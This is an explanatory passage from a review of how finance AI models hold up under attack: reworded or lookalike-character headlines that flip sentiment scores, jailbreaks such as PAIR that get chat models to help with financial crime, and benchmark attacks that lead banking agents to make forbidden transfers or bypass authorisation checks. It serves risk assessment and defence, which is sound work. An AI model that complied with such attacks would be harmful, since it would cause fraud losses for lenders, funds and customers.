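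### Why refusing and classifying need separate scores

FinBERT can only output a sentiment label, so it can't help anyone launder money, and its jailbreak success rate would be zero. But GPT-4o's paraphrases changed its answer on 30% of Financial PhraseBank sentences. A score that combined the two measures would make FinBERT look more robust just because it can't answer harmful requests.

Misunderstanding the input also has opposite effects in the two tests. It will probably make a sentiment model mislabel a reworded sentence, but it makes a chat model unlikely to give a useful answer to a disguised request, which counts as resisting the attack. This is probably what happened with XuanYuan and FlipAttack. A more capable model might classify the reworded sentence correctly and also understand the disguised request, so its score would improve on the first test and could get worse on the second,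 where its protection comes mainly from safety training.

Ding and colleagues also asked the models to identify fraud in payment records, which allows an indirect check. GPT-5 scored 98.8 for refusing harmful prompts but only 26.2 for detecting fraud, while DeepSeek-V3 scored 68.4 and 71.6. ICE-INTERN, a finance-tuned model, scored 80.8 for refusals and zero for fraud detection. Across all 22 models, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.04, so a model's refusal score is almost no help in predicting its fraud score. Some of the lowest fraud scores may come from answers that reached the 512-token limit, but excluding the three models that scored below 10 changes the correlation only to about −0.12. The check is limited because payment records differ from reworded headlines and none of the sentiment attacks were tested on XuanYuan.

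Financial training can make a model better at recognising harmful requests when it is designed to. In *FinGuard*, Dou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on examples generated from 3,120 Chinese regulatory documents. They paired requests to break a rule with similar but legitimate ones, so a question about fabricating accounts might be paired with one about spotting fabricated accounts. The detector reached an F1 of 90 on users' requests and 85 on models' answers, compared with 79 and 64 for a general model with about 50 times as many parameters. The test examples came from the same process as the training data, which gave the detector an advantage. The detector also does no more than flag violations, and a chat model that recognises a violation may still help with it.

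### When the model can carry out the transaction

An agent with access to a bank's software can make a money-laundering transfer itself, rather than only explain to a user how to do it. *FinVault* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten general models as agents in 31 simulated workplaces, with tasks such as approving loans and reviewing cross-border payments. Each workplace has permission checks, a log of the agent's actions and a database that the agent can change.

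The researchers defined 107 weaknesses based on real regulatory violations, such as approving a fraudulent application or bypassing an authorisation check. They attacked each in eight ways, for 856 attacks in total. An attack succeeds only if a tool call, the state of the business records and the conversation all meet the conditions for a violation. If an agent promises a forbidden transfer but never makes it, the attack fails, although a judge that reads only the agent's answer might count the promise as compliance.

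| Model | Attacks that succeeded | Weaknesses exploited by at least one attack |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max | 50.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-4o | 37.6% | 71.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 27.1% | 57.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 23.6% | 55.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 7.4% | 20.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 6.7% | 26.2% |

Haiku resisted slightly more attacks than the other Claude model, but the successful ones were spread over more weaknesses. If each attack on Haiku had an independent 6.7% chance of success, at least one of eight would work about 43% of the time. The actual figure is 26%, so the successes are still concentrated in certain weaknesses, which a bank could look for and fix.

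*FinSafetyBench* also tested DeepSeek-V3.2, and PAIR got it to help with 89% of the sampled crime requests. Attacks succeeded much less often when the model acted as an agent, but this doesn't show that agents are safer. PAIR keeps revising a request in response to the model's answers, while the attacks on agents came from a prepared set. An attack on an agent also succeeds only if the agent completes a specific forbidden action, which is harder than describing one.

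Attacks on insurance tasks succeeded 34% of the time on average, twice the rate for credit and lending (17%). Yang and colleagues think this is because lending follows clearer numerical rules, while insurance staff more often have to interpret policies and make exceptions.

They attribute the Claude models' low rates partly to a tendency to ask for clarification instead of acting on an ambiguous request. Asking is sensible before an irreversible payment, but it would be a nuisance if the models also did it before ordinary ones. The success rates don't measure how often each agent completed legitimate work. None of the ten models was finance-tuned, so it is unknown whether XuanYuan would be safer or more dangerous with access to a payment system.

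Separate safety filters missed many of the attacks and flagged some legitimate requests. Llama Guard 4, the best of the three general filters tested, detected 61% of the attacks but flagged 30% of the legitimate requests. The filter with the fewest false alarms flagged 12% of legitimate requests and detected only 22% of the attacks.

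## What a misread text costs a trader or a lender

A sentiment model can misread good news as neutral or as bad, and reading it as bad can cost a trader twice as much. Suppose a fund would hold $100,000 of a share after a positive headline, and the share then rises 2%. The table shows how much worse off each misreading leaves the fund under three simple trading rules.

| Trading rule | Positive misread as neutral | Positive misread as negative |
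|---|---|---|
| Buy on good news, sell short on bad news, otherwise hold cash | $2,000 | $4,000 |
| Buy on good news, otherwise hold cash | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Hold the share unless the news is bad, then hold cash | $0 | $2,000 |

The trading system that Rizvani and colleagues built follows the first rule. If the model reads the headline as neutral, the system closes the position and the fund misses a $2,000 gain. If the model reads it as negative, the system reverses the position and the fund also loses $2,000 on the short sale. If one model misreads 20 of 100 such headlines as neutral and another misreads 20 as negative, both have a flip rate of 20%, but the first model's errors cost $40,000 and the second's cost $80,000.

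Real signals are much less reliable than this. If the share rises 2% after 55% of positive headlines and falls 2% after the rest, a correct reading earns only $200 on average. Misreading a positive headline as neutral then costs the trader $200 on average, and misreading it as negative costs $400. In the 45% of cases where the share falls, either misreading leaves the trader better off, which is one reason why some attacks raise a fund's return.

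When GPT-4o paraphrased the text, FinGPT's errors were mostly moves to neutral, while FinBERT also switched some answers between positive and negative. FinGPT's pattern is better for a fund that sells short, but not for one that only buys on good news and otherwise holds cash. For the fund that sells short, mean absolute error is a better guide than flip rate because it counts a reversal as twice the error of a move to neutral, which matches the change in the fund's position.

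### When is the more robust model worth its lower return?

Rizvani and colleagues advise firms to weigh the risk of an attack against normal revenue, but they don't do the calculation. Their published figures allow a rough estimate. Without an attack, the fund returned 19.5% over 14 months with FinLLaMA and 16.8% with o3. Putting lookalike characters in one company's headlines for one day changed the return by an average of 3.9 percentage points with FinLLaMA and 0.5 with o3.

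Let p be the chance that such a day occurs during the 14 months. If every change is a loss, the two models have the same expected return when

19.5 − 3.9p = 16.8 − 0.5p

so p = 2.7/3.4, or about 79%. FinLLaMA is the better choice if an attack is less likely than that, and o3 if it is more likely. The next table gives the same calculation for all three finance-tuned models. Its last column replaces the average change with the worst one for each model.

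| Model | Return without attack | Lead over o3 (points) | Average change (points) | Break-even chance | Break-even chance, worst day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinLLaMA | 19.5% | 2.7 | 3.9 | 79% | 19% |
| FinBERT | 19.2% | 2.4 | 4.46 | 61% | 15% |
| FinGPT | 17.0% | 0.2 | 4.0 | 6% | 1% |

FinGPT earned hardly more than o3, so even a small risk of attack justifies switching to o3. The results for hidden text are similar, with switching breaking even at an 82% chance of attack for FinLLaMA and a 6% chance for FinGPT. Among the general models, o3 had both the highest normal return and the smallest losses, so choosing between them involves no such trade-off.

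The average describes an attacker who picks a stock and a day at random. The worst-day column describes one with perfect timing, which is unrealistic because the loss depends on later prices that the attacker can't know. A well-informed attacker might do better than chance, for example by waiting for major news. A firm that cares mainly about the worst outcome might choose o3 anyway, because the lookalike attack on its worst day left the fund with a return of 14.8% using o3 and 3.5% using FinLLaMA.

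### How far to trust the 79%

FinLLaMA's lead of 2.7 points is the least reliable number in the calculation. It comes from a single backtest, and losing one company's headlines for one day changed FinLLaMA's return by more than that on average, so a few lucky trades could account for the whole lead. If the true lead were 1 point, the break-even chance would be 29%. There would be no reason to accept FinLLaMA's fragility if o3 were the more profitable model. The average changes in return are also doubtful, since most of them look like FinBERT's figure scaled by how often each model failed to recognise the company.

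The calculation also treats every change in return as a loss, although some attacks increased the fund's return. Only FinBERT has a published average that subtracts gains from losses. That average is 3.67 points instead of 4.46, and using it raises FinBERT's break-even chance from 61% to about 76%. The revised calculation still counts all of o3's changes as losses, but they are so small that correcting this would make little difference.

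A real attacker might attack more than once. If the losses simply added up, o3 would overtake FinLLaMA at about one attacked day every 18 months, and FinGPT at one every 20 years. But they may not, because one changed trade affects the cash available for later ones. It is also unclear how often such attacks happen. The two incidents that Rizvani and colleagues cite, the 2013 hack of the Associated Press's Twitter account and a fraud involving the technology company Emulex, used false news that anyone could read.

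Model fees are missing too, but they probably matter little here. OpenAI charges for each use of o3, while a firm can run FinLLaMA on its own computers. The backtest involved about 6,000 headlines. Scoring them at an assumed 5 cents each would cost $300, or 0.03% of the fund's $1 million. That would raise FinGPT's break-even chance from about 6% to 7% and hardly affect FinLLaMA's. Fees would matter more to a small fund that scores news about thousands of companies.

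### A filter can reverse the choice

A filter that stops the attack removes most of the reason to choose a more robust model. If it stops a share q of attacks on either model, FinLLaMA's break-even chance of an attempted attack becomes 0.79/(1 − q), which reaches 100% when q is about 21%. With a better filter, FinLLaMA has the higher expected return even if someone is certain to attempt one attack. For FinGPT, the filter would have to stop about 94% of attacks.

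If an attacker used only the lookalike characters that Rizvani and colleagues' own filter lists, the filter would restore FinLLaMA's full lead of 2.7 points, minus whatever is lost when it damages genuine headlines. The firm would also need to know how the filter performs against new substitutions.

A firm could also use both models, with o3 recognising the companies and FinLLaMA scoring the headlines, since lookalikes mainly affect the recognition of companies. o3 was also better than FinLLaMA at recognising companies in unaltered headlines (96.7% against 90.9%), so the combination might improve returns even when there is no attack. Nobody has published a test of it, and it would not protect against hidden text.

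### When the borrower writes the text

In lending, the person who benefits from a misreading often writes the text. Peer-to-peer platforms such as the US company Lending Club have let borrowers explain in their own words why they want a loan, and investors decide whether to fund it. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* (2024) uses BERT to turn these descriptions into a risk score. Kriebel and Stitz (2022), in *Credit Default Prediction from User-Generated Text in Peer-to-Peer Lending Using Deep Learning*, found that even short descriptions significantly improve predictions of default, so lenders have a reason to use them despite the risk of manipulation.

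Schwab and Kriebel (2026), in *Mitigating adversarial attacks on transformer models in credit scoring*, tested that risk on peer-to-peer lending data, using transformers (the model family that includes BERT and GPT) to predict default from borrowers' text. Small edits that kept the meaning of a loan description substantially changed the models' outputs. For example, an edit might change "I want to pay off my credit cards" to "I would like to clear my credit card balances", which could change the predicted risk even though the borrower's finances are the same.

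The paper's abstract mentions no finance-tuned model and doesn't report how large the changes in predicted default were. The study is therefore evidence that text-based credit models can be fragile, but it doesn't help settle whether finance tuning makes them more or less fragile.

Schwab and Kriebel connect the changed predictions to mispriced loans, which hurt lenders and borrowers in different ways. Take an invented one-year loan of $10,000. If the borrower defaults, the lender recovers 40% of the principal, and the lender wants an expected return of 5%. With a predicted default probability d, the lender must charge an interest rate r such that

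(1 − d)(1 + r) + 0.4d = 1.05

Suppose the borrower's true default probability is 10%.

| Predicted default | Interest rate | Interest paid if the loan is repaid | Lender's true expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 9.1% | $915 | 2.2% |
| 10% | 12.2% | $1,222 | 5.0% |
| 15% | 16.5% | $1,647 | 8.8% |

If the model underestimates the risk, the lender loses more than half of the return it wanted. If the model overestimates the risk, the lender profits from the error only if the borrower accepts a rate more than four percentage points too high. A borrower with a better offer elsewhere will leave, and the lender will earn nothing.

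A borrower who tampers with a description wants a lower predicted risk, so deliberate attacks should mostly cost the lender money. Accidental differences in wording can raise or lower the predicted risk, so an honest borrower may pay more because of an unlucky phrase. A test limited to edits that lower the predicted risk would miss this harm to borrowers.

Schwab and Kriebel found in an economic analysis that more robust models reduce mispricing and improve outcomes for all parties. That can hardly be true of every individual, since a borrower who would have got a cheap loan through clever wording loses that advantage. It is more plausible for borrowers as a group, because lenders have to recover losses on underpriced loans from someone, and overpricing drives away people who would have repaid.

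### Retraining on attacks, or reading only the topics

Adversarial training, the first remedy Schwab and Kriebel tested, improved robustness without making the predictions worse. Liu and colleagues got a worse result with FinBERT, where ChameleonAttack still succeeded three times out of four after such training. But ChameleonAttack adds a sentence, which is a much stronger attack than the small edits Schwab and Kriebel used.

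*Adversarial Training for Tabular Credit Scoring* (2026) shows what to check before relying on this remedy. It also uses peer-to-peer loans, but its attacks change the borrower's numerical data instead of text. The next table gives a transformer's AUC for ranking defaulted loans as riskier than repaid ones. FGSM uses gradients to push the data towards a wrong answer in one step, and PGD does the same in several steps. DeepFool looks for the smallest change that alters the answer, and salt-and-pepper noise sets random values to extremes.

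| Attack in the test | Ordinary training | Training on FGSM attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.901 | 0.897 |
| FGSM | 0.873 | 0.952 |
| PGD | 0.872 | 0.954 |
| DeepFool | 0.878 | 0.891 |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | 0.855 | 0.852 |

Training on FGSM attacks helped a lot against FGSM and the similar PGD, slightly against DeepFool, and not at all against random noise. A lender that retrains its model on synonym swaps shouldn't assume the model will also resist whole-sentence paraphrases.

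The retrained model scores higher under FGSM and PGD than on unaltered loans, which is suspicious because an attack shouldn't make defaults easier to predict. This is probably because these attacks use the correct answer to decide whether to raise or lower each number, and the model has learned to recognise those changes. A real borrower's changes wouldn't give away the answer in this way, so the gain in robustness is probably exaggerated.

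After the training, accuracy on unaltered loans rose from 81.5% to 84.8%, but the share of defaults that the model caught fell from 77.3% to 68.4%. Among the roughly 62,600 loans in the test, it missed about 1,100 more defaults and wrongly flagged about 3,200 fewer good loans. The lender therefore loses money from the change if a missed default costs more than about three times as much as a rejected good loan. In the invented example above, it costs nearly five times as much, because a default loses $6,000 and a good loan earns $1,222. Since the AUC hardly changed, the lender could probably avoid most of this loss by lowering the predicted risk at which it rejects a loan.

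Schwab and Kriebel's other remedy was topic modelling, which describes a text by its mix of subjects. A borrower's story might be 70% about credit-card debt, 20% about medical bills and 10% about work. They found this representation more stable and easier to interpret. Changing one word barely affects the mix, and a loan officer can see which subjects raised the predicted risk.

These methods are stable because they ignore much of the wording, but they may lose useful information as a result. *Credit Risk Meets Large Language Models* lists their inability to fully grasp nuance and context as a drawback. Kriebel and Stitz's results suggest that the loss would be tolerable. Deep learning beat the other methods in almost all cases, but topic models and word counts also extracted substantial information about credit risk. They also found that simple neural networks that average a text's word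 embeddings performed about as well as BERT and RoBERTa, so the most complex models may add little here.

Topic models still depend on which words appear, and financial word lists gave the wrong result almost every time GPT-3 rewrote whole sentences. Having a chatbot rewrite the entire loan description might therefore shift its topics far more than changing a few words would. Topic modelling also can't stop a borrower from leaving out medical bills, so the lender has to check the description against bank statements or other records.

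### What a firm should measure first

In the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), three US bank regulators define model risk as a model's potential to cause adverse financial consequences, which may result from decisions based on its output. A flip rate alone does not measure that risk. The regulators recommend more rigorous testing for complex models and for models that affect larger portfolios or more important decisions. The guidance is not enforceable, and they expect it to be most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets.

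It also excludes generative and agentic AI. The regulators apply its principles to other AI models, so a bank's use of FinBERT to classify text seems to be covered, while GPT-4o and FinGPT are not. FinLLaMA is borderline because it is built on a generative model but outputs a class. Coverage depends on a model's design, so financial training makes no difference. The regulators still expect banks to use their own risk management to determine suitable controls for tools that fall outside its scope.

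The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued a framework for its examiners on generative and agentic systems in November 2026. According to the National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems*, adversarial testing and red-teaming (having people try to make the system fail) are among the ways to show that controls work. The framework creates no new requirements. Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026) reports that the framework's examples put real-time credit decisions in the highest of four risk tiers and AI-assisted underwriting in the second.

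The most useful test for a firm uses its own headlines or loan applications, prepared by the software it normally uses. Testing on Financial PhraseBank can't show whether that software keeps hidden text, and some models were trained on its sentences. Under the US regulators' guidance, model testing also includes a critical assessment of the data and inputs, as well as tests on data from outside the training sample and from later periods. Zeng and colleagues found that researchers still validate many defences on simplified benchmarks instead of under real operating conditions.

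The test should also give the attacker realistic access. Someone who tampers with a news feed may never learn how the fund's model scored the headline. A loan applicant may see the interest rate and, if the lender allows several quotes, can try a new wording each time. Limiting the number of quotes, or comparing each new description with the applicant's earlier ones, would make this harder. Keeping the model secret gives only partial protection, because attackers can develop their edits on a substitute model, a method Zeng and colleagues list among the established attacks on private financial models.

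For each altered text, the firm should record which way the answer moved and what the resulting decision would have cost. A fund can rerun its trades, and a lender can recalculate the interest rate and the expected return. Baviskar (2025), in *Adversarial Robustness in Financial Machine Learning*, applies such measures to attacks on credit-scoring and fraud models, including expected loss, value at risk (a loss that the firm should exceed only 5% of the time) and expected shortfall (the average loss in that worst 5%). The last two are useful because two models can have the same expected loss even if one occasionally causes very large losses.

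As a baseline for these costs, the firm should also make harmless edits and measure how much money they gain or lose. It should also measure what each defence costs when nobody attacks, including the cost of rejecting genuine headlines and turning away good borrowers. The cost of an attack can vary a lot within one portfolio. In Rizvani and colleagues' simulations with FinBERT, lookalike characters in Nvidia's headlines cost the fund an average of 1.7 points, compared with 3.7 for all ten companies.

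A firm that buys its model from a vendor can run all these tests without seeing the code, because it only has to submit altered text and record the answers. The US regulators' guidance applies the same principles to vendor models as to a bank's own. But one round of tests may not be enough, because a vendor can update the model at any time. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes that the OCC raises this problem for generative systems, whose behaviour can also change with a new prompt. o3's resistance to lookalikes, for instance, was measured on one version with one prompt, and the firm would have to repeat the test if either changed.
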